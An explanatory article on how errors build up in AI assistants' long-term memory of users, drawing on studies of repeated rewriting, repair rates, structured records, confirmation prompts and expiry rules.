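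The tracer makes many mistakes itself. With GPT-5.4, it named the right type of error in 54% of the 160 cases and the exact faulty operation in 38%, although it did better on Mem0, with 70% and 59%. Even so, when Deng and colleagues used its findings to decide which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite, Mem0's score on LoCoMo rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. When they rewrote prompts without these findings, the score fell to 44.7%.

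The findings about updates apply to a version of Mem0 that revised and deleted entries. According to Mem0's page on the algorithm, the new version only adds entries, so a changed fact sits next to the old one. Mem0 writes in its documentation that the earlier approach would destroy the order of events, and it credits the change with a gain of 42.1 points, by its own scoring, on questions about time. Adding entries without rewriting them avoids damaging the old ones, but the system must then select between "User is vegetarian" and "User eats fish" during retrieval.

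### Experiments with repeated consolidation

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of many rewrites using ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few grids of coloured squares. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The model then wrote itself a memory of general lessons from these same puzzles, with access to the correct solutions each time.

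When the model drew its lessons from all the puzzles in one update, it kept solving every puzzle through 50 rounds of refreshing the memory. When it rewrote the memory after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. Both cases used the same puzzles and solutions, so the difference came from how the model updated its memory.

Chance could play a large part with only 19 puzzles, so Zhang and colleagues ran a larger version ten times on 33 puzzles. Without memory, the model solved 58.5% of them on an average attempt. With a memory, it solved 55.1% after the first round of updates and 38.5% after the tenth. The comparison with no memory may be slightly unfair, because the researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve without one. But the model used a memory in both the first and tenth rounds, so the selection can't explain the drop of nearly 17 points between them.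 That drop is the best evidence here that damage from rewriting accumulates.

Stronger models also did worse as updates continued. In another test, a coding agent could inspect, revise and delete its own memory as it worked through 400 steps:

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
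| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Chance alone would produce some fall from each model's best score, but GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended up 10 points below their scores without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 still benefited from its memory after 400 steps, though less than at its peak.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that early lessons anchor later ones, so a small mistake carries into the next rewrite. They found that the models grouped puzzles that didn't belong together, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and fitted their lessons too closely to a run of similar puzzles. Records of user preferences could go wrong in similar ways. A system might merge requests for a formal tone in cover letters and in messages to the bank into "User prefers formal writing". A user who spends two months planning a wedding might get a profile mostly about weddings.

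An illustrative calculation shows how such losses add up. Suppose an entry reads "User prefers formal writing in cover letters", and each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping the words "in cover letters". If every rewrite starts from the previous version, the chance that those words survive 20 rewrites is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Once a detail is lost from a memory entry, it can't be recovered from that entry. If each rewrite starts from the original conversation and has a 95% chance of keeping the detail, the chance that the latest version contains it stays at 95%. The risk of losing details from a synthesized profile such as ChatGPT's therefore depends largely on how much each new version relies on the old one.

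Access to the original material also helped the agents that solved puzzles. Agents that could choose whether to keep past solutions, delete them or turn them into lessons mostly kept them, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to write lessons every round. Agents that could not write lessons at all did as well as those that could choose.

These results may exaggerate the danger to stored preferences. A lesson about puzzles must generalize to new ones, and a model can easily get that generalization wrong. "User is vegetarian" needs no generalizing, and a model can copy it many times without changing it. The experiments are probably a better guide to profiles, which combine many remarks into a few broad statements.

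Copying can also preserve an error. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write each new summary of their progress from the previous summary, their last action and their current observations. A claim-by-claim examination of one run found that incorrect claims survived from summary to summary even when the agent's observations contradicted them. The paper distinguishes these claims from errors that return after a correction. A single run can show only that this is possible, but a claim found in ten successive summaries may be one mistake copied nine times.

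There is even less evidence that preferences grow stronger as a system rewrites them. Lam and colleagues give an illustration in which a mild preference becomes more pronounced through repeated summarizing, but they did not measure this effect.

Memory systems lose some information when they first record it. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026), a study of how conversational agents use their memory, found that Mem0 and MemU wrote fewer and less informative entries as single sessions got longer. A long history can therefore contain poor entries even if the system never rewrites them.

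### How repairs limit the share of wrong entries

A simple model shows why errors can pile up in one memory and level off in another. Suppose that in each session, a correct entry has a probability e of turning wrong, and a wrong entry has a probability r of being right again by the end, because the user or the system repairs it. If w is the share of entries that are wrong now, the share after the next session is

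w′ = w(1 − r) + (1 − w)e

The share stops changing when as many entries go wrong as get repaired, or (1 − w)e = wr. Solving for w gives

w = e ÷ (e + r)

If e is 2% and r is 18%, the long-run share of wrong entries is 10%. If r is only 2%, it is 50%. Starting from a memory with no errors, the share grows like this:

| Chance of repair per session | After 10 sessions | After 50 sessions | Long run |
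|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 17% | 44% | 50% |

After ten sessions, the two memories differ by only 8 percentage points, so a short test could miss most of the problem. Without repairs, every entry would eventually be wrong.

In the long run, the share of wrong entries depends only on the ratio of e, the rate of new errors, to r, the repair rate. When both are 2%, either doubling r or halving e lowers that share from 50% to 33%.

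Even if users never correct entries by hand, r can be above zero. Suppose that in 8% of sessions, the user says something that shows an entry is wrong, and the system updates the entry in a quarter of those cases, about the rate at which Mem0 made updates correctly in HaluMem. Then r is 2%. Since users seldom open the memory page to repair entries, much of r probably depends on such remarks and how the system handles them.

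In the model, e and r are constant over time and the same for every entry, entries go wrong independently, and the system never adds or removes entries. None of these assumptions holds for real memories.

Repair rates probably vary widely between entries, since users notice unwanted suggestions sooner than missing ones. Suppose half of the entries have a repair rate of 18% and the other half 2%. In the long run, 10% of the first half and 50% of the second half are wrong, or 30% overall. Using the average repair rate of 10% in the formula would give only 17%.

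The model also leaves out compounding, because wrong entries don't make other entries more likely to go wrong. To include it, suppose that the chance of a correct entry turning wrong is 2% plus a tenth of the share that is already wrong:

e = 0.02 + 0.1w

In an invented example with a repair rate of 18%, compounding raises the long-run share of wrong entries from 10% to 17%. If the repair rate is only 2%, the share rises from 50% to 84%, so the same amount of compounding adds far more wrong entries when a memory is rarely repaired.

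### What works against compounding

An explicit correction is the most direct repair. When the user says "I'm not vegetarian, that recipe was for a guest", the system has a clear statement that contradicts the old inference and can replace the false entry. But it may not find the entries derived from the false one, such as the note about plant-based iron. STALE's Type II conflicts are hard for the same reason.

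Fresh evidence can also correct an entry, as long as it doesn't come from the assistant's own suggestions. If the woman recorded as preferring quiet restaurants asks for a lively bar for her birthday, that request is her own choice. But evidence that the system has counted too often takes longer to undo. If each request for a lively place divides the odds by 3, she has to make three of them to bring the odds from 81:4 back to 3:4, where they stood before the bookings. An assistant that occasionally offers something outside the profile would collect this kind of evidence sooner.

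Entries that the system never retrieves do little harm. The note that a ChatGPT user had learned what a Gantt chart is will probably never shape an answer, so it won't produce misleading evidence either. Systems that put every entry into every prompt have less of this protection, and a background process may still use an unretrieved entry when it rewrites a profile. Nobody has a reason to correct an unused entry, so any error in it will still be there when a question finally brings it up.

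Preserving the original record protects against damage from rewriting, but it doesn't correct an entry that was wrong from the start. *Reglos* (2026), a personal memory agent, never overwrites facts, links each one to the messages it came from, and lets the user undo any memory. It still records a preference stated about a sister or a colleague as the user's own.

### Real accounts over time

In tests with simulated users by Uddin and colleagues, memory systems relied more on outdated information as the history grew from a week to three months. But those users changed their preferences many times, so the result may reflect the growing number of changes more than earlier errors causing later ones.

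The figures from the studies of real ChatGPT accounts don't show whether ChatGPT's memory of a particular person became more or less accurate as she kept using it. Dash and colleagues' published figures pool the entries from all the accounts, and so do Garimella's counts.

To find out, researchers could ask the same people to check their entries every month for a year. Counting the entries that went from right to wrong would estimate e, and counting those that went from wrong to right would estimate r. This would not separate compounding from ordinary changes in people's lives, since an entry can go out of date regardless of what other entries say. To isolate compounding, researchers could add a harmless false entry to some volunteers' accounts, with their consent, and compare the number of related entries that appeared there with the number in accounts without it.

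## Which designs reduce these errors, and at what cost?

Designers can lower the share of wrong entries in a memory by preventing more errors or correcting more of them. An entry such as "User is vegan" makes both hard because it omits the evidence for the claim. If the system wrote it after a user asked, "Can you give me a vegan lasagne recipe for Saturday?", the entry would not show that it was based on a single recipe request.

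### One claim, seven fields

A structured record stores a claim together with the evidence for it. For the lasagne request, the claim "User is vegan" could have these fields:

| Field | Content | Error it helps prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | User | Storing the assistant's own suggestion as the user's words | Confusion when the user speaks for someone else |
| Holder | Unknown: the user or a guest | Recording a guest's diet as the user's | A wrong guess, if she never said who would eat |
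| Date | 3 May 2026 | Ranking an old remark above its replacement | A change she never mentions |
| Basis | Inferred from one recipe request | Presenting a guess as her own statement | A bad inference |
| Scope | Saturday's meal | Applying a one-off request to every meal | A wrong scope, if she gave none |
| Confidence | 32% | Acting on weak evidence as if it were certain | Overconfidence in the model that supplies the number |
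| Review date | 3 August 2026 | Keeping a stale memory indefinitely | Errors before August |

Recording "unknown" for whose preference it is can be useful. The assistant then has a reason to offer a vegan dish alongside other dishes, or to ask who is coming to dinner.

The fields help only if the system fills them in carefully and the model uses them. The profile that Rehberger extracted from ChatGPT had a confidence field, but it was set to "high" on every entry he saw. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, models often acted on a claim even when the entry attributed it to someone else. Ordinary software can act on some fields in place of the model, for example by leaving an entry out of the prompt after its review date.

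Records like this also take up space in the prompt. Including 200 records of 60 words each would add 12,000 words, while 200 three-word entries would add 600. The software could keep the full record in a database and give the model only a short version, such as "User may be vegan (guess from one recipe request, May 2026)".

Some products for developers already store part of this. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* describes a service that sorts memories into facts, events, instructions and tasks. Each memory gets a topic key, such as "editor preference". When a new fact has the same key as an old one, the service marks the old one as superseded but keeps it. Tasks lose priority when the session ends. The service also stores the original messages word for word.

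If this service classed the lasagne request as a task, the memory would soon fade, but if it classed the request as a fact about her diet, the memory would stay until a newer fact with the same key replaced it. Topic keys also do little to resolve implicit conflicts, since a broken leg and a cycling commute would probably have different keys. CUPMEM, the prototype from the STALE study, searches related topics for this reason.

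Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that shows which agent and session a memory came from. A developer could use it to find the lasagne conversation, though the log wouldn't by itself show who the lasagne was for.

### When a guess is worth storing

Whether to store a guess depends on how likely it is to be right and on the harm from each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that the claim is right, W the cost of a wrong entry, and M the cost of a missing one. The expected cost of storing the claim is (1 − p)W, and the expected cost of leaving it out is pM. Storing is better when

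(1 − p)W < pM, or p > W ÷ (W + M)

Suppose a wrong entry does three times as much harm as a missing one. The system should then store a claim only if p, the probability that the claim is true, is above 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 3/4. That ratio is plausible for a diet. A vegan whose diet isn't recorded has to type "I'm vegan" again, while a meat-eater recorded as vegan might get worse suggestions for months without noticing.

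In that example, a user who asks for a vegan recipe has a 32% chance of being vegan, well below the 3/4 needed to justify storing "User is vegan". Storing it for all 140 users who asked would incur a penalty of 3 for each of the 95 who aren't vegan, or 285 in total. Storing it for none of them would incur a penalty of 1 for each of the 45 who are, or 45 in total. A second, independent request would raise the probability to 81%, which is enough.

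Other claims have different costs:

| Claim | Cost if wrong | Cost if missing | Store if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is vegan | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| User likes Nirvana | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| User is allergic to peanuts | 1 | 100 | about 1% |

A mistake about an allergy can do more harm than one about music. If the entry for a peanut allergy is missing, the user could end up in hospital, while a false entry only keeps peanuts out of her recipes. The system should therefore delete an allergy entry only if it is at least 99% sure that the allergy is gone.

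A wrong entry does much less harm if the system words it as a guess, such as "may be vegan." If that wording lowers W from 3 to 0.3 and still saves vegans the same trouble, the threshold falls to 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or 23%, and the 32% guess becomes worth storing.

All of this assumes the system can estimate p accurately. A model that sets p at 90% for every user who asks for a vegan recipe would pass the threshold each time and be wrong about two-thirds of them.

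### Separate stores for facts, events and rules

MemGuard, built by Ha and colleagues, is designed to keep an assistant from mistaking one kind of memory for another. In their example, the assistant has stored a fact, that ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma; an event, that a friend of the user took ibuprofen and felt better; and a rule, to recommend common painkillers for headaches. When the user asks whether to take ibuprofen, a search by topic may rank the friend's good experience above the warning.

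MemGuard splits a conversation into small pieces and labels each as a fact, an event or a rule for how to act, then rereads the conversation once for anything it missed. It stores each type separately and compares a new piece only with the 20 most similar memories of the same type, so an event can't overwrite a fact. A graph records how the pieces relate across stores.

When a question arrives, a model estimates how useful each type of memory will be and divides the retrieval limit among the types in proportion. If the limit is 20 memories and the weights are 0.6 for facts, 0.3 for events and 0.1 for rules, it retrieves 12 facts, 6 events and 2 rules. It then follows the graph to add related memories that the search missed.

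MemGuard would store "User made a vegan lasagne for a guest" as an event and could not merge it with a fact about the user's own diet. But a dislike of spicy food is a fact whether it is the user's or her father's, so separating memories by type doesn't prevent misattribution unless the wording also identifies the father as the one with the dislike.

Ha and colleagues tested MemGuard on HaluMem, the benchmark with invented users:

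| Measure | MemGuard | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| Facts correctly extracted | 90.5% | 74.1% (MemOS) |
| Accuracy of entries | 89.5% | 61.9% (Mem0, graph version) |
| Updates correct | 70.8% | 62.1% (MemOS) |
| Questions answered correctly | 59.5% | 67.2% (MemOS) |

MemGuard's large lead in accuracy may be overstated because the systems were tested with different models. MemGuard ran on GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-4.1 as the judge, while the other systems' scores came from the original study, which used GPT-4o for both. Ha and colleagues call the comparison conservative because GPT-4o is the stronger model. But when they ran MemGuard with GPT-4o on a random fifth of the data, its accuracy fell to 74.5%, reducing its lead from about 28 points to 13. The smaller sample may explain part of the fall.

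Better entries also didn't produce the best answers. MemGuard controls what reaches the model, and the model can still misread it or answer badly.

On PerLTQA, another benchmark of long-term memory, a version of the design with one shared store answered 76.3% of questions correctly. Splitting the store by type lowered this to 69.7%, because related evidence ended up in different places. Choosing which stores to search brought it back up to 74.2%. Also following the graph raised it to 79.4%, so the whole design gained about three points over a shared store.

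MemGuard is also slow to add entries, taking an average of 17.8 seconds for ten, while the other systems in the comparison took less than 1.5 seconds. Adding entries in the background could spare users the wait, but the computing would still cost money. Searching took 0.65 seconds, about the same as in the other systems.

### Learning from people when memory helps

An accurate entry can still make an answer worse. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people want their memories used, by asking them to judge answers to their own questions. The participants built a profile from their ChatGPT accounts, edited it, and added events from the past month. One of three models then answered each question twice, once with nine retrieved memories and once with none. After quality checks, 821 judgments from 87 people remained.

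The researchers also varied how strongly the instructions encouraged the model to use the memories:

| Instruction | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if it clearly improves the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The small advantage for memory under the most cautious instruction could easily be due to chance. Preferences also varied by model. Under the middle instruction, people preferred answers with memory from Claude Opus 5 (48.1% to 36.5%) and GPT-5.2 (44.1% to 34.9%), but answers without memory from Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5% to 30.7%).

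These figures don't show how memory performs in ordinary use. The researchers picked the 15 pairs per person in which memory changed the answer most. They also left out questions that depended on earlier conversations, such as a request to continue last week's meal plan, which the user would clearly want ChatGPT to remember.

The researchers then trained a model to predict which answer a person would prefer. A language model scores each pair of answers on 12 features, three of them about memory, such as whether the answer assumes more about the user than the question supports. The predictor combines the scores:

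P(user prefers the answer with memory) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂)

Each x compares the two answers on one feature, each w is a weight learned from people's choices, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

For people whose choices it had not seen in training, the predictor was right on 72.8% of the 291 pairs where they had a clear preference. Always choosing the answer without memory would have been right 55.0% of the time, and GPT-5.2 acting as a judge was right 58.1% of the time. There may be little room for improvement, because participants did not always repeat their own choices. When ten of them redid the task three days later, they chose the same side in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first expressed a strong preference.

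GPT-5.2 also favoured personalization more than people did. When the researchers combined its verdicts from both presentation orders, it chose the answer with memory in 67.2% of the clear pairs, compared with 45.0% for the participants. A company that tuned its assistant with such a judge would push it to use memories more than users want.

The predictor's two largest weights favour answers that have more headings and are longer, a bias that an assistant trained on it might learn. Without the memory features, the predictor was still right 67.0% of the time. The researchers haven't yet used it to train an assistant, so its effect on real answers is unknown.

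Collecting the judgments was fairly cheap, at roughly $7 per person for about half an hour's work at $14 an hour. But the predictor learns what people prefer on average, and one user may welcome references to her children that another finds intrusive. It also can't detect false entries, because its only inputs are the question, the memories and the two answers.

### Asking before saving

The user can usually tell the assistant right away what it would otherwise have to guess. If the assistant asks, "Is the vegan lasagne for you or for guests?", her answer can keep it from recording a one-off request as a standing preference or a guest's diet as hers. Her answer can also keep it from storing a suggestion she ignored.

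The price is an interruption. With the costs used above, suppose that a question costs 0.2 and the user always answers correctly. Asking is worthwhile if it costs less than both of the alternatives:

0.2 < p × 1 and 0.2 < (1 − p) × 3

Asking the user is the best choice when p is between 20% and 93%. For the lasagne, p is 32%, so leaving the entry out has an expected loss of 0.32, and asking is better. If the interruption counts as a loss of 0.5, the range shrinks to between 50% and 83%, and the system should leave the lasagne entry out without asking.

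The number of questions could be manageable. If the assistant had asked only about entries that the user hadn't stated or paraphrased, each person whose account Dash and colleagues studied would have received about seven questions over at least 90 days of active use. A synthesized profile would require many more, and the system often draws its inferences after the conversation has ended.

Asking users to confirm a memory works only if they read the question. A user in a hurry may tap "yes" to "Remember that you're vegan?" just to get her recipe, and the entry would then look as if she had confirmed it. The memory benchmarks don't test for this. A model can also easily ask too much, and judges rated most of the questions added by Sun and He's system as unnecessary. A notice after saving, like Copilot's, interrupts less but treats silence as agreement.

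Another option is to review many changes at once. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a process, also called dreaming, that reviews an agent's past sessions and reorganizes its memory. Mint's *Claude can now 'dream'* reports that developers can let it update memory automatically or check the changes first. The process reads up to 100 sessions and writes a new store, leaving the original unchanged. Developers can also instruct it, for example, to keep coding preferences and ignore temporary debugging conversations.

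This feature is for developers, whose work gives them a reason to read a list of changes. A user asked to approve 40 changes to her profile at the end of the month may have forgotten the lasagne by then, and she might approve them all without reading them.

Asking users to confirm an entry can't prevent it from going out of date. Illingworth wrote the rule about peer-reviewed work himself, so asking him to confirm it at the time would not have helped.

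### Projects and temporary chats

ChatGPT users can limit memory to a project. According to OpenAI, chats in a project with project-only memory can draw on each other but not on anything outside the project, and outside chats can't draw on them. This helps prevent ChatGPT from applying accurate memories in the wrong context. If a user asks for a formal tone in a job-hunting project, that preference won't affect a birthday message written outside it. Del Rosario's divorce could likewise have stayed out of his work chats.

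When each project has a separate memory, the user has to repeat herself. If she mentions her peanut allergy in a project for recipes, the assistant won't know about it when she plans a holiday in another. Separate memories can also make stale entries more common. If she is a vegetarian and starts eating fish, she may say so only in the recipe project, and the holiday project will still list her as a vegetarian. Every other error can still occur within a project.

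ChatGPT's locked chats can use what ChatGPT already remembers, but new messages in them don't personalize other chats. If the user permanently unlocks a locked chat, the whole conversation may feed into memory.

A temporary chat works similarly but doesn't appear in the chat history. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that the user chooses before her first message whether the chat can use her existing memories, and can't change this later. In either case, the chat doesn't create or update memories. Temporary chats therefore suit the conversations that cause the most trouble when the assistant extracts memories, such as role-play, stock-market games, and questions asked on behalf of a child. Choosing not to use existing memories also keeps them from influencing the answers, which helps a user who wants a second opinion on her landlord.

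A temporary chat helps only if the user knows in advance that the conversation is unrepresentative of her preferences, and few people asking for a lasagne recipe would consider that. She also loses the chat unless she saves it. Saving it turns it into a regular chat, which may shape later answers even if she started it without personalization.

Temporary chats discard corrections too. If she mentions there that she now eats fish, the main memory stays wrong.

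### Expiry dates

Automatic expiry is meant to deal with stale memory, and the storage threshold can be used to decide when an entry should come up for review. If 2% of diets change each month, as in the earlier example, the chance that a diet entry is still correct falls to the threshold of 3/4 after about 14 months. An entry such as "User is looking for a job" might have a 20% chance of going out of date each month, and would reach the threshold in less than six weeks. A single expiry period would therefore keep some entries too long and remove others too soon.

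Deleting the diet entries at 14 months would be no better than keeping them. Of every 100 entries, 75 would still be right and 25 would be wrong. With a penalty of 1 for each right entry deleted and 3 for each wrong entry kept, either choice gives a total of 75. Asking the user about all 100, with a penalty of 0.2 per question, would give a total of only 20. It is therefore better to ask about an entry on its review date than to delete it, at least when the user is willing to answer.

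For an allergy, the same costs that justify storing it on weak evidence mean that it should practically never expire by age alone.

### Turning memory off, or storing less

Turning memory off prevents every error that depends on a stored entry. The user then has to repeat her diet, her job and her children's ages whenever they matter. She can reduce this work by putting the most important facts in custom instructions, which OpenAI treats as separate from memory. She has to keep those instructions up to date herself.

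An agent with outdated memory can perform worse than one with no memory. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. But memory helped on a test of answering questions from a database, where Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* (IT之家). Both results come from agents doing tasks, so neither shows whether an ordinary user would be better off with memory on.

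The database test comes from Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), which concerns the notes that agents keep for their own tasks, not user preferences. The paper also gives some evidence on whether storing more notes helps. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian account of the research, describes two Claude models playing the video game Pokémon Red for about 10,000 steps each. The older Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 files and won one badge, while the newer Fable 5 won four badges with ten files containing less than a twentieth of the text.

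Fable 5 is a much stronger model than Sonnet 3.7, so it would probably have won more badges whatever notes it kept. Thomas, in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, also points out that each model played only one game. The account of what went wrong is more useful than the score. Sonnet 3.7 recorded details that soon changed, and once spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable 5 mostly recorded what it couldn't read off the screen, such as strategies it had tried.

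In another run, Claude recorded a building on the wrong side of a mountain in its notes, and fell off the same ledge three times as a result. It could find and correct the mistake only because it still had the word-for-word log of the session to compare with its notes. It then reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps.

Such checks use computing power, so a company can't repeat them for every note. Qubit reports that the researchers suggest checking a note more often if it could easily go out of date or if the model uses it a lot. By that standard, a note about diet that the assistant uses every week to plan dinner needs more frequent checks than a note about musical taste that it has never used.
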